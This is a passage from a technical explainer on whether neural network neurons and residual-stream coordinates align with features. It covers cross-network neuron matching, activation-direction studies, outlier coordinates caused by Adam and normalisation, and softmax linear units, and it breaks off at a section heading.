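This is evidence that training fitted the weights to the axes. Rotating the inputs to the activation function preserves all their information, but the function then discards different parts of it than it did during training. The test doesn't need a list of concepts, so it usefully complements Network Dissection but can't establish whether a person could understand any of the neurons.

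### Why separately trained networks have different neurons

If every network gave the same features a neuron each, two networks trained on the same data would have the same neurons in a different order. Brown and colleagues tested this by looking for the best one-to-one pairing between the neurons of two networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data:

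$$\max_{p} \sum_{i} \text{Cov}\left(X^{1}_{i},\, X^{2}_{p(i)}\right)$$

Here $X^1_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in the first network, and $p$ pairs that neuron with one in the second. A value near 1 on the reported scale would mean that the two sets of neurons are nearly reorderings of each other.

The networks stayed far from that, and making them up to 32 times wider hardly changed how well they matched. Except among the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones.

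This was surprising because earlier work had found evidence for the opposite. Researchers had reordered the neurons of one network to match another's and then averaged the two networks' weights. For wide networks on CIFAR-10, the averaged network lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy, which suggested that the two had learned nearly the same neurons. Brown and colleagues found that averaging works better in wide networks even without reordering, and even when one of the two networks is random. They conclude that wide networks tolerate noise well, and that successful averaging overstates how similar the neurons are.

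A trained network depends on its own axes, but another network can do equally well with different ones. The early layers seem to determine which axes a network uses. Brown and colleagues trained one network, copied its first two blocks into a second, froze them, and trained the rest from a new random start. The neurons in the two networks then matched significantly better. This worked for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and for a vision transformer on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset. Both networks have residual connections, which may carry the axes of the early blocks to the later ones.

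The mismatch could mean that the two networks learned different features, or that they learned the same ones and spread them differently across neurons. Suppose one network has a dog neuron and a car neuron, while the other has neurons for "dog plus car" and "dog minus car". If the two features vary independently and by the same amount, the best pairing gives correlations of only 0.71, although both networks represent the same two features. Spreading each feature over more neurons lowers the correlations further. The reported values are also averages over all layers, so a minority of neurons could match well without raising the averages much.

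### Sweeping a direction through activation space

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* takes a more direct approach, and asks where activation vectors point. It starts with two of the directions that the activation function privileges, and turns a unit vector $\hat b(\theta)$ through a full circle in the plane they define. At each angle it counts the activation vectors inside a cone around $\hat b(\theta)$:

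$$f(\theta) = \frac{\left|\{d \in D : \hat d \cdot \hat b(\theta) \geq \epsilon\}\right|}{|D|}$$

$D$ is the set of activation vectors, and $\hat d$ is $d$ scaled to length 1. With $\epsilon = 0.9$, the cone covers directions within about 26 degrees of its centre. The method repeats the sweep for every pair of privileged directions. If activations cluster around perpendicular axes, the count peaks at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. If they cluster halfway between the axes, it peaks at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees. If they are spread evenly, the count stays roughly flat.

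The experiments separate the privileged directions from the coordinate axes, which normally coincide. For a set of perpendicular unit vectors $\hat b_i$, one can apply tanh along those vectors instead of along the coordinates:

$$\sigma(x) = \sum_i \tanh(x \cdot \hat b_i)\, \hat b_i$$

The networks were autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input after passing it through a small middle layer. In the main example, the inputs were handwritten digits and the middle layer had 24 dimensions. Before training, very few vectors fell inside the cone at any angle. After training, the count rose and fell in step with the privileged directions. At its peak, the count reached around 90% of the dataset in some planes and almost none of it in many others. Sweeping the cone through random planes or planes defined by the ordinary coordinate axes gave no comparable signal.

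That is good causal evidence, because moving the function's directions moved the clusters. This network also had no activation function immediately before the middle layer, so tanh could not have put the vectors in those positions by itself, and the encoder's trained weights must have done so.

The clusters didn't always sit on the privileged directions. The study also used functions with more or fewer directions, spread as evenly as possible. With one more direction than the layer has dimensions (in a plane, three directions 120 degrees apart), activations gathered away from the directions in the small autoencoders but around them in the larger ones. With many more directions, activations gathered around them in one case (40 directions in 10 dimensions) and away from them in another (96 directions in 24 dimensions), although the second effect only appeared with a much wider cone. So the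 function determined which directions mattered, but whether activations gathered around or away from them also varied with the network.

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* suggests that networks may use diagonal directions because they provide more capacity. Ten perpendicular axes give 20 directions, counting positive and negative, but there are 2^10 = 1,024 diagonals between them, one for each combination of signs. A network that uses the diagonals has more directions for features, but the features interfere with each other more.

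Neither result necessarily describes features, because an activation vector is usually a sum of several features. If two features lie exactly on two axes and are both present at full strength, the activation vector is (1, 1), which points halfway between the axes. Activations can therefore fall between the axes even when the features are perfectly aligned with them. Activations near an axis show only that one coordinate dominates on those inputs.

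Some of the privileged directions seemed interpretable. In a larger autoencoder trained on CIFAR photographs, one direction had strongly negative values for ships and aeroplanes and positive values for frogs, horses and deer, so it appeared to distinguish sky and water from land. Several other directions in the layer behaved almost identically. But these examples were hand-picked and interpreted after the fact, and other directions in the same layer showed no such pattern.

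### Removing the privileged basis

Every network in that study privileged some set of directions, so the results couldn't show what happens when no directions are privileged. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (Bird, 2025) makes that comparison using pairs of autoencoders that differ only in their activation function. One applies tanh to each coordinate, and the other uses the isotropic version, which applies tanh to the vector's length.

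The two functions are identical along the axes but differ elsewhere. For example, the elementwise function sends (1, 1) to about (0.76, 0.76), and the isotropic one to about (0.63, 0.63). Bird removed other sources of preferred directions from the networks as far as possible, so that any consistent difference would come from the activation function.

Bird visualized the activation vectors by projecting them onto planes defined by pairs of axes, keeping only vectors within about 41 degrees of each plane. Unlike the rotating cone, this method preserves the vectors' lengths. With the elementwise function, the activations tended to collapse into narrow clusters arranged according to the function's symmetry, whereas with the isotropic function they tended to remain a smooth continuum. Variants of leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small number instead of setting them to zero, showed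 a similar difference.

An isotropic network can still form clusters through its biases if they suit the data. Bird claims that elementwise functions add clusters that the task doesn't require. A preliminary result links the clustering to higher reconstruction error, so it may hurt the network's performance, though it may also help interpretability.

I find the causal claim persuasive for these networks, but they are very small. In the examples the earlier study reports, the middle layers had 10 or 24 dimensions, whereas an MLP layer in a language model has thousands of neurons. Bird also avoided adaptive optimisers and normalisation, which language models use and which might themselves privilege certain directions. Neither these two studies nor the work on rotated image classifiers tested a language model.

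### Monosemantic relative to what?

All of this assumes some way of saying what the features are. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, gives a simple example of how much depends on that choice. The task is to decide which quadrant of the plane a point (x, y) belongs to. One hand-built network has four neurons in its first layer:

$$\text{ReLU}(x), \quad \text{ReLU}(-x), \quad \text{ReLU}(y), \quad \text{ReLU}(-y)$$

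Each detects the sign of one coordinate, so Bleher calls this network monosemantic. A second network has only three:

$$\text{ReLU}(x+y), \quad \text{ReLU}(-x+y), \quad \text{ReLU}(-x-y)$$

Each of these mixes both coordinates, so this network is polysemantic. But one could also describe the inputs with axes turned by 45 degrees:

$$u = \frac{x+y}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{y-x}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Now the second network's neurons respond to u, v and −u, one coordinate each, while the first network's neurons respond to mixtures of u and v, since $x = (u-v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $y = (u+v)/\sqrt{2}$. Neither network has changed, so, as Bleher puts it, "Any assignment of semantics is necessarily ours."

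I think this is right about the label, but some lists of features are still better than others. For this task, x and y are preferable because knowing that x is positive rules out two of the four quadrants, while knowing that u is positive rules out only one. The first network classifies every test point correctly, and the second gets 86.6% right. Anyone can work out which properties this task depends on, but nobody can yet do that for English text.

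Network Dissection has a milder form of the same problem. It scores units against Broden's 1,197 concepts, so a different list would give a different count, and Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit that detects something outside the list scores badly. But people chose these concepts without reference to AlexNet's neurons. If the list had no special relation to those neurons, a random rotation should have matched it about as well, and the 80% drop would be hard to explain. The problem is more serious for claims that a particular neuron is monosemantic than for comparisons of neurons with other directions by the same standard.

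Bleher also trained networks with the same layer sizes as the hand-built ones. In the trained network with four first-layer neurons, two of the neurons depended mainly on one coordinate and the other two mixed both. A shortage of neurons can't explain the mixing, because the hand-built network does the task perfectly with four monosemantic neurons. The trained network was 99.7% accurate, so separating the coordinates would have improved its accuracy very little.

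## The residual stream and its outlier coordinates

Every network in those tests either had an activation function that acts on particular directions or had a twin that did, so some alignment was not very surprising. Alignment would be harder to explain in a transformer's residual stream, because no activation function acts on it and nothing obvious in the architecture distinguishes one coordinate from another. Yet in trained language models, a few of these coordinates hold values many times larger than the rest.

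### Rotating the whole network

Every part of a transformer that uses the residual stream does so through a matrix. The embedding matrix $W_E$ writes the first vector for each token. Attention and MLP layers read the stream through one set of matrices and write to it through another, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ reads the final vector to predict the next token. The change of basis that works for a layer without an activation function therefore also works for the whole network at once, which is why Elhage and colleagues classed the stream as non-privileged in their 2021 paper.

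Take an invertible matrix $M$. Multiply it into everything that writes to the stream, including constant offsets, and multiply its inverse into everything that reads:

$$W_E \to M W_E, \qquad W_{\text{out}} \to M W_{\text{out}}, \qquad W_{\text{in}} \to W_{\text{in}}M^{-1}, \qquad W_U \to W_U M^{-1}$$

The first vector is now $Mx$ instead of $x$. A layer that reads it computes $W_{\text{in}}M^{-1}Mx = W_{\text{in}}x$, so its hidden activations $a$ are the same as before. When it writes, the stream becomes

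$$Mx + M W_{\text{out}}\,a = M(x + W_{\text{out}}\,a)$$

The altered stream therefore stays $M$ times the original after every layer, and the unembedding matrix cancels $M$ at the end. The nonlinear parts of the network receive the same inputs as before, so the result holds however nonlinear they are.

This works for every invertible $M$ as long as only matrices touch the stream. Real transformers also normalise the vector before each layer reads it, which narrows the choice. The test for RMSNorm, which divides by the root-mean-square size, is the same as for an activation function. Some matrix $N$ has to satisfy

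$$\text{RMSNorm}(Mx) = N\,\text{RMSNorm}(x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

The left side points along $Mx$ and the right side along $Nx$. In two or more dimensions, the invertible matrices $M$ and $N$ can give the same direction for every $x$ only if one is a multiple of the other. $M$ must then change every vector's length by the same factor, so it is a rotation or a reflection, apart from an overall change of scale.

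Doubling the first coordinate, for example, doesn't pass. In two dimensions, RMSNorm turns (1, 0) into (1.41, 0). Doubling the first coordinate, normalising and then halving it gives (0.71, 0), which is half the correct size, although (0, 1) comes out right. Leaving out the halving would fix (1, 0), but it would turn (1, 1) into (1.26, 0.63) instead of (1, 1).

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves the rotation case. The proof requires an RMSNorm without a separate scale for each coordinate. Most models have such scales, but one can first multiply them into the matrices applied to the normalised vector.

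LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which depends on the basis. The subtraction removes a vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1), so LayerNorm distinguishes that direction from all others, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. For example, subtracting the mean turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), but rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives (0, 1.41), which the subtraction turns into (−0.71, 0.71). This dependence is weak because every coordinate contributes equally to (1, 1, …, 1), so it gives no reason for coordinate 7 to behave differently from coordinate 8. Ashkboos and colleagues remove it by folding the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, which turns a LayerNorm transformer into an equivalent RMSNorm one that allows any rotation of the stream.

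*SliceGPT* (2024) uses this rotational symmetry to shrink models. It rotates the stream so that activations vary most along the first coordinates and least along the last, then deletes the last coordinates and the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Meta's Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on standard tasks. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) applies the same symmetry to private inference. Its proof allows any rotation of the stream but only permutations of the MLP layers' hidden units.

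### The outliers

Engineers found the large coordinates while trying to save memory through quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. A common 8-bit scheme divides a set of numbers by the largest absolute value among them and rounds each result to one of 255 evenly spaced levels. If the largest value is 3, the levels are about 0.02 apart in the original units. If the set also contains a 60, they are about 0.47 apart, and the scheme rounds every number between -0.23 and 0.23 to zero.

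Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, traced the failure of such schemes in large language models to values up to 20 times larger than those in other coordinates. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if it reached an absolute value of at least 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% of the token positions. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 such values, all in six coordinates. The pattern appeared in models from three different software frameworks, so a bug is unlikely to explain it.

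Outliers seemed to spread suddenly as models grew. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers affected rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions from 35% to 75%. The increase was gradual when Dettmers and colleagues ordered the same models by how well they predicted text instead of by size.

Setting the outlier coordinates to zero raised the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 600 to 1,000%, compared with about 0.1% for zeroing seven random coordinates.

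All of this would be unexpected in a stream without a privileged basis. Nothing would favor storing a strong feature along an axis, so the feature's direction should be effectively random. A random direction in 1,280 dimensions has a typical component of $1/\sqrt{1280}$, or about 0.03, along each axis. A feature of strength 60 would then add about 1.7 to a typical coordinate, and a value of 60 in one coordinate would be extremely unlikely.

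### Why kurtosis should be 3

Elhage and colleagues (2023) studied why outliers in the residual stream lie on coordinate axes, but not what they represent. They first reproduced the effect in a model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-dimensional residual stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once over a test set of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens each.

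The threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so they also wanted a measure that didn't need one. They chose *kurtosis*, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For one token's vector, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ across its $d$ coordinates, it is

$$\text{Kurt}(x) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{x_i - \mu}{s}\right)^4$$

They averaged this over many tokens. Without a privileged basis, the expected value is 3. Drawing $d$ independent numbers from a normal distribution and rescaling the resulting vector to length 1 gives a random direction, because such vectors are equally likely to point in every direction. So if features have random directions, the coordinates of each feature's direction look like draws from a normal distribution. An activation vector is a weighted sum of these directions, and a sum of independent normal variables is also normal. Its coordinates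 should therefore also look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3 whatever its width.

Kurtosis uses fourth powers, so a few large values can raise it greatly. If 1,279 coordinates are normally distributed and one more is 20 times their standard deviation, the kurtosis rises from 3 to about 74. A vector that lies exactly on an axis of a 1,280-dimensional space has a kurtosis of about 1,278. A vector on a diagonal, with coordinates of equal absolute value and half of them negative, has a kurtosis of 1.

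The test is better at detecting a privileged basis than at excluding one. Elhage and colleagues point out that the kurtosis could also be 3 if feature strengths were normally distributed. They expect most features to be absent most of the time, which would rule this out.

In the 200-million-parameter model, the kurtosis was far above 3. Randomly rotating the same activation vectors lowered it to almost exactly 3, as the argument predicts.

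### Normalisation and rounding errors

LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the outlier coordinates, since it's the only operation in the forward pass that depends on the stream's basis. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with an RMSNorm with a single learned scale for the whole vector. The new model performed as well as the old one, and its activations were at least as heavy-tailed.

*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) reached the same conclusion with several kinds of normalisation. Outliers appeared with all of them, and the kurtosis was highest in a version with no learned parameters.

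Rounding was another possible cause of the outlier coordinates. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding a small number to a very large one discards part of the small one. Keeping strong features in their own coordinates might avoid this error. Elhage and colleagues tested this on the trained RMSNorm model by rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. With perfect arithmetic, the rotation would change nothing, so any change in the model's loss must come from rounding. The loss was about 3.02 before the rotation, and the changes were tiny compared with the differences between training runs that start from different random weights. The symmetry therefore holds in a real model as well as in theory.

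Rounding could still matter during training, when it also affects the gradients. So they trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer reads $Rx$ instead of $x$ and multiplies its output by $R^{T}$ before writing it, with the same $R$ throughout. In the "independent rotations" model, each read and each write has its own rotation. Neither change limits what the network can compute, because the product of a rotation and a weight matrix is just another weight matrix. Both models trained essentially as well as the original.

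| Model | Kurtosis in the stream | Kurtosis after the rotation, as an MLP layer reads it |
|---|---|---|
| No rotation | Far above 3 | No separate rotated basis |
| Shared rotation | Almost exactly 3 | About as high as in the original model |
| Independent rotations | Almost exactly 3 | Slightly raised, mainly in early layers |

In the shared-rotation model, the computer stores and adds up the stream in different coordinates from those in which the layers' weights operate. Normally the two are the same. If outliers arose to protect the additions from rounding errors, they should have appeared in the coordinates used for storage and addition, but they appeared in those used by the weights. I'd count this as strong evidence against the rounding hypothesis, as do Elhage and colleagues.

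The independent rotations show that no single layer produces large outliers by itself. In that model, an axis for one layer is a random mixture of coordinates for the next, so a large value that one layer writes along its own axis doesn't lie along an axis of any other layer. Large outliers seem to need many layers that read and write in the same coordinates.

### How an optimiser can prefer a basis

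This left the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. The simplest one is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves all the weights against the gradient $g$ with one step size $\eta$. Adam, the usual choice for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient ($m$) and one of its squared gradient ($v$), and divides one by the root of the other:

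$$\text{SGD:}\quad w \leftarrow w - \eta\, g \qquad\qquad \text{Adam:}\quad w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i} + \epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is tiny and mainly prevents division by zero. Weights with consistently small gradients therefore take steps about as large as those with consistently large gradients.

Suppose a network has two weights and the gradient is (3, 1). SGD takes a step along (3, 1), whichever axes we use. On Adam's first step, after the standard correction for averages that start at zero, $m_i$ is $g_i$ and $\sqrt{v_i}$ is $|g_i|$, so both weights change by the same amount and the step lies along (1, 1). Now rotate the axes so that the same gradient has coordinates (1.41, 2.83). Adam again changes both coordinates equally, but this step lies along (1, 0) in the original axes. So rotating the network's parameters before training changes where Adam takes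 them.

The weights that write to coordinate 7 of the stream form the seventh row of each layer's $W_{\text{out}}$, so axes in the space of weights correspond to axes in the stream. A rotated copy of a trained network performs exactly as well as the original, but Adam may not be equally likely to reach both. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues considered Adam the strongest remaining explanation for the outlier coordinates, but did not call it proven.

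It's less clear why Adam's preference should take the form of a few enormous coordinates. He and colleagues offer part of an answer in an identity. Let $X$ hold the activation vectors of $n$ inputs as rows, scaled so that its average squared entry is 1. Then

$$n^2 d \cdot K(X) + \sum_{i \neq j}\left(X^{T}X\right)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta}\left(XX^{T}\right)_{\alpha\beta}^2$$

The kurtosis $K$ here differs from the one above because it compares the coordinates' average sizes over all inputs. It ranges from 1, when all coordinates are equally large, to $d$, when only one is nonzero. The second term measures how strongly different coordinates vary together. The right side measures both the lengths of the vectors for different inputs and how similar those vectors are.

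For a single input in two dimensions, the vector (1.41, 0) has $K = 2$, so the first term is 4 and the second is 0. Rotating it to (1, 1) gives $K = 1$ and makes both terms 2, which leaves the total at 4. If training makes the vectors for different inputs more alike, the right side grows, so either the outliers or the correlations between coordinates must grow too. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, He and colleagues found the most extreme outliers in the layer where the vectors were most alike, with $K$ above 1,000 and an average similarity above 0.8.

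But a rotation leaves the right side unchanged, so the identity can't explain why the increase goes into single coordinates. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) argues that Adam builds up correlations between coordinates inefficiently, which forces the increase into the first term. This argument is plausible, but it comes from work on image compression, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their own reasoning is not fully rigorous.

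### Changing the optimiser

In a more direct test, researchers trained the same 12-million-parameter transformer with Adam and with SGD on a dataset of simple children's stories. The excess kurtosis (the kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero throughout training with SGD and momentum, which averages recent gradients without rescaling them for individual weights. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the comparison was practical only because the model was tiny.

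In this model, then, Adam caused the outliers. SGD is as likely to produce a network with a strong feature on one axis as any rotated version of that network, and almost all of the rotated versions spread the feature over many coordinates.

He and colleagues also tried less drastic changes. One was to use SOAP, an optimiser that applies Adam's scaling after rotating the parameters into a basis that it updates during training. In a LayerNorm model with about 125 million parameters, this reduced $K$ from 61.4 to 5.1. SOAP still scales each coordinate separately, but in a different basis, so this is good evidence that the choice of coordinates matters. Raising $\epsilon$, which makes Adam's scaling less adaptive, reduced $K$ to 43.6.

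They also found that Adam alone does not fully explain the high values of $K$. When they removed the normalisation layers and made other changes to keep training stable, $K$ fell from 61.4 to 12.0 with the same Adam settings. In models with 7 billion parameters, $K$ exceeded 600 with normalisation and stayed below 10 without it. They suspect that the optimiser and the normalisation interact, even when the normalisation has no per-coordinate parameters. A component that privileges no basis could thus strengthen a basis preference that comes from elsewhere.

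Muon is a newer optimiser that doesn't scale weights individually. It factors the gradient of a whole weight matrix into rotation, stretch and rotation, $G = U\Sigma V^{T}$, and drops the stretch:

$$U\Sigma V^{T} \;\to\; UV^{T}$$

Rotating the gradient from $G$ to $RG$ changes Muon's update from $UV^{T}$ to $RUV^{T}$. The update rotates in the same way as the gradient, so Muon, like SGD, has no preferred axes.

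In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is enough by training models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Their full recipe combines Muon, an RMSNorm with a single scale, and an extra learned matrix that mixes the coordinates of the token embeddings.

| Training recipe | Excess kurtosis |
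|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 |
| Muon for the embeddings too | 361.35 |
| Full recipe, with Adam for the embeddings | 0.04 |

Changing the optimiser for most of the network barely reduced the outliers when Adam still trained the embeddings. When only one of the two architectural changes was added to this version, excess kurtosis was still 67 or 703, depending on the change. Park and colleagues infer that once outliers form anywhere in a network, they spread through the rest. This fits the independent-rotations result, where layers without common coordinates produced almost no outliers.

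The value of 361 without Adam on the embeddings is harder to explain if Adam is the only cause. That model still had a learned scale for every coordinate in its normalisation layers. Elhage and colleagues had removed those scales, kept Adam and still found outliers. Together, these results suggest that per-coordinate scales and Adam can each produce outliers without the other. The near-zero result with SGD doesn't settle this, because that model was more than a hundred times smaller. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) likewise cautions that one has to separate the optimiser's contribution from the architecture's in the full recipe.

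An optimiser without per-coordinate scaling doesn't guarantee small coordinates either. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) compared six optimisers on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, using the ratio of the largest coordinate to the median one. Muon had the lowest ratio, but Shampoo, which also lacks per-coordinate scaling, had the highest, above Adam's close variant AdamW. This seems to conflict with He and colleagues' finding that optimisers of Shampoo's kind reduce outliers. Part of the difference may be that Vlassis and colleagues measured at the end of the network, where He and colleagues had found similar kurtosis even in quite different architectures.

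The optimiser may also matter less once a model has outliers. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Adam and Muon for fine-tuning an already trained model and found only small differences in kurtosis.

### Large values and meaningful features

Zeroing the outlier coordinates ruins a model that has them, but a model trained without outliers performs about as well as one with them. Before quantisation, the model that Park and colleagues trained with the full recipe averaged 41.4 over ten benchmarks, and their Adam model averaged 41.5. They then trained both versions on a trillion tokens, and the full recipe still produced no outliers.

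The layers of an Adam-trained model have learned to rely on what those six or so coordinates contain, so deleting them does great damage. A different model can store equivalent information along other directions, with no large value in any single coordinate, so there is no contradiction.

*QuaRot* (2024) rotates the residual stream of a trained network before quantising it, which spreads the outliers over all the coordinates without changing the unquantised output. In Park and colleagues' tests, rounding the Adam-trained model to 4 bits gave a perplexity of about 14,476, and QuaRot reduced this to 16.6. However, *OffQ* (2026) still describes 4-bit models as unreliable even with the best rotation-based methods.

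Some of the large values may play a role in attention. Many attention heads direct most of their attention to the first token or to punctuation, apparently to do nothing when they have nothing useful to add. Earlier researchers had proposed that this behaviour, called an *attention sink*, produces the very large activations, but Park and colleagues found attention sinks in their outlier-free model too. The vectors that the heads compare had large values in a few coordinates in the Adam model, but these values were spread over many coordinates in the outlier-free model. If attention sinks do let heads do nothing, a coordinate could be huge because it helps a head do this, which is a real function but not a property of the text like "this sentence is about royalty".

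So a large coordinate is poor evidence for an interpretable feature. It could contain one such feature, several, or a quantity that only makes sense to someone who knows how a particular attention head works. This also makes Bird's decision to avoid adaptive optimisers when comparing activation functions look sensible.

Other researchers have looked for special directions in the stream that don't depend on its coordinates. Guda (2026) uses the direction that the unembedding matrix assigns to the token a model is about to predict, and reports that it lies 84 to 87 degrees from the directions in which activations vary most. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions are usually about 89 degrees apart, so the angle alone is not remarkable. This direction has a known role in the computation and turns with the stream when one rotates the whole model, so it is special in a different sense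 from a coordinate that Adam has made large.

The kurtosis test can't show whether the stream's non-outlier coordinates align with features. Kurtosis depends on fourth powers, so a few dozen outliers can dominate it, and in the 200-million-parameter model at least 1,220 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer never exceeded the threshold. Testing for alignment would require comparing the non-outlier coordinates with other directions in the stream, as in Network Dissection.

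## How softmax linear units work

The hidden layer of an MLP is a more promising place to look for interpretable features than the residual stream, but many of its neurons are polysemantic. In June 2022, Elhage and colleagues proposed the softmax linear unit, an activation function intended to make features align with single neurons during training.

*Softmax Linear Units* compares designing a neural network for interpretability to designing hardware. A program may be easier to reverse engineer if it uses processor instructions built for a particular purpose, and the people who try to reverse engineer neural networks can also choose the architecture. The alternative was to untangle superposition after training, but the paper's approach was based on the intuition that avoiding it, if possible, would be easier.

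The researchers also expected that reducing superposition might make the model worse, so they planned to look for changes that might reduce polysemanticity and then check whether any of them preserved performance.

### Making spread-out features costly

The softmax linear unit combines lateral inhibition, approximate sparsity and superlinearity, all of which put a feature at a disadvantage if it is spread over many neurons.

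Lateral inhibition is a term from neuroscience. *Learning local discrete features in explainable-by-design convolutional neural networks* (2024), which builds a lateral inhibition layer into image classifiers, defines it as a mechanism by which a winning neuron amplifies its own activation and inhibits the others. A feature spread over ten neurons needs all ten to be active together, so it comes through weakly if they suppress each other. A feature with its own neuron is not weakened in this way.

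Approximate sparsity means that only a few neurons are strongly active on any one input, while the rest have activations close to zero but not exactly zero. If a piece of text contains five features, five active neurons are enough when each feature has its own neuron, but up to 100 have to be active when each feature is spread over 20. A layer with room for only a few strong activations therefore favours giving each feature its own neuron.

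A function is superlinear if doubling its input more than doubles its output. Squaring, for example, turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into (16, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) into (4, 4, 4, 4). Both inputs have length 4, but the outputs have lengths 16 and 8, so concentrating a feature on one neuron instead of spreading it across four doubles the size of the output. ReLU leaves both vectors unchanged, so it gives no such advantage.

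Superposition is thought to result from a shortage of neurons, but adding neurons may not end the shortage, because a larger model may also use more features.

### From a sigmoid to a softmax

GeLU is approximately $z \cdot \text{sigmoid}(1.7z)$. The sigmoid works as a gate between 0 and 1 that determines how much of $z$ gets through. One can also write it as

$$\text{sigmoid}(u) = \frac{e^{u}}{e^{u} + e^{0}}$$

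which is the first output of a softmax applied to the pair $(u, 0)$. A GeLU neuron therefore competes only with a constant zero, and its gate opens whenever its own input is large. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a softmax over the whole layer and dropped the 1.7. With $z = W_{\text{in}}\,x$ as the input to the activation function, the *softmax linear unit*, or SoLU, is

$$\text{SoLU}(z)_i = z_i \cdot \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

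The gates of all the neurons now add up to 1, so one gate can open further only if others close.

For the input (4, 1, 4, 1), the exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7, 54.6 and 2.7, which sum to about 114.6. The gates are therefore 0.476 for each 4 and 0.024 for each 1. Multiplying each gate by its input gives the first row of the table.

| Input | GeLU | SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (4.0, 0.85, 4.0, 0.85) | (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02) |
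| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4.0, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

In the first row, the large inputs are 4 times the small ones, and SoLU raises that ratio to about 80. SoLU by itself never makes a number larger, because a gate never exceeds 1. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the effect as shrinking small outputs and amplifying large ones, which is true only of their relative sizes.

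The slopes of the function show the inhibition directly. Writing $s_i$ for the gate of neuron $i$,

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{SoLU}_i}{\partial z_j} = -z_i\, s_i\, s_j \quad (j \neq i), \qquad \frac{\partial\, \text{SoLU}_i}{\partial z_i} = s_i\left(1 + z_i(1 - s_i)\right)$$

In a softmax linear unit layer, raising the input of one neuron lowers the output of every other neuron that has a positive input. For example, in a layer of four, a neuron with an input of 1 has an output of 0.48 if the other inputs are zero. If one of those inputs rises to 4, the output drops to 0.05. A GeLU neuron with an input of 1 would output 0.85 in both cases.

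The second slope matters for training because it scales the gradient that reaches a neuron's incoming weights. For the input (4, 0, 0, 0), it is about 1.15 for the first neuron and 0.02 for each of the others. The weights of the neuron that responds most to an input therefore change most, which should make that neuron more specialised. *Learning local discrete features in explainable-by-design convolutional neural networks* includes a proof of the same kind of effect for its own softmax-based layer, which amplifies the gradients of the most active neuron relative to those of the others.

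### Why a feature spread over many neurons shrinks

Suppose a feature has strength 4 in a layer of four neurons. It could lie on one neuron, or be spread evenly over two or four. The activation function's input vector has length 4 in each case, but SoLU changes that length by very different amounts.

| Input | Length after GeLU | Length after SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| (2.83, 2.83, 0, 0) | 4.0 | 1.9 |
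| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 3.9 | 1.0 |

If $k$ neurons are equally active, their gates are equal and sum to at most 1, so each gate is at most $1/k$ and the output is at most $1/k$ times as long as the input. GeLU preserves nearly all of a feature's strength however the network spreads it across neurons, whereas SoLU removes most of it unless the feature lies close to an axis.

The larger the layer, the larger a neuron's input must be to dominate the softmax. In a layer of 4,096 neurons with all other inputs at zero, the other neurons contribute 4,095 to the denominator. An input of 4 contributes only 54.6, and its output is about 0.05. The input has to reach about 8.3 before the neuron contributes half of the denominator, and at 12 the output is 11.7. Large models split each layer across several processors, so Elhage and colleagues computed the softmax separately over each processor's share of the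 neurons, normalizing each neuron only against others in its group. In informal experiments, this made no substantial difference to performance or interpretability.

SoLU also suppresses features that are perfectly aligned with neurons, if they occur together. Suppose the first neuron responds to dogs and the third to cars. A text about both might give the input (4, 0, 4, 0), and the two neurons would each output 1.96, compared with 3.8 for a text about only one of them. The function treats this input the same as a single feature spread over two neurons. So SoLU could make a model worse even if the model had no superposition.

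### The cost in performance

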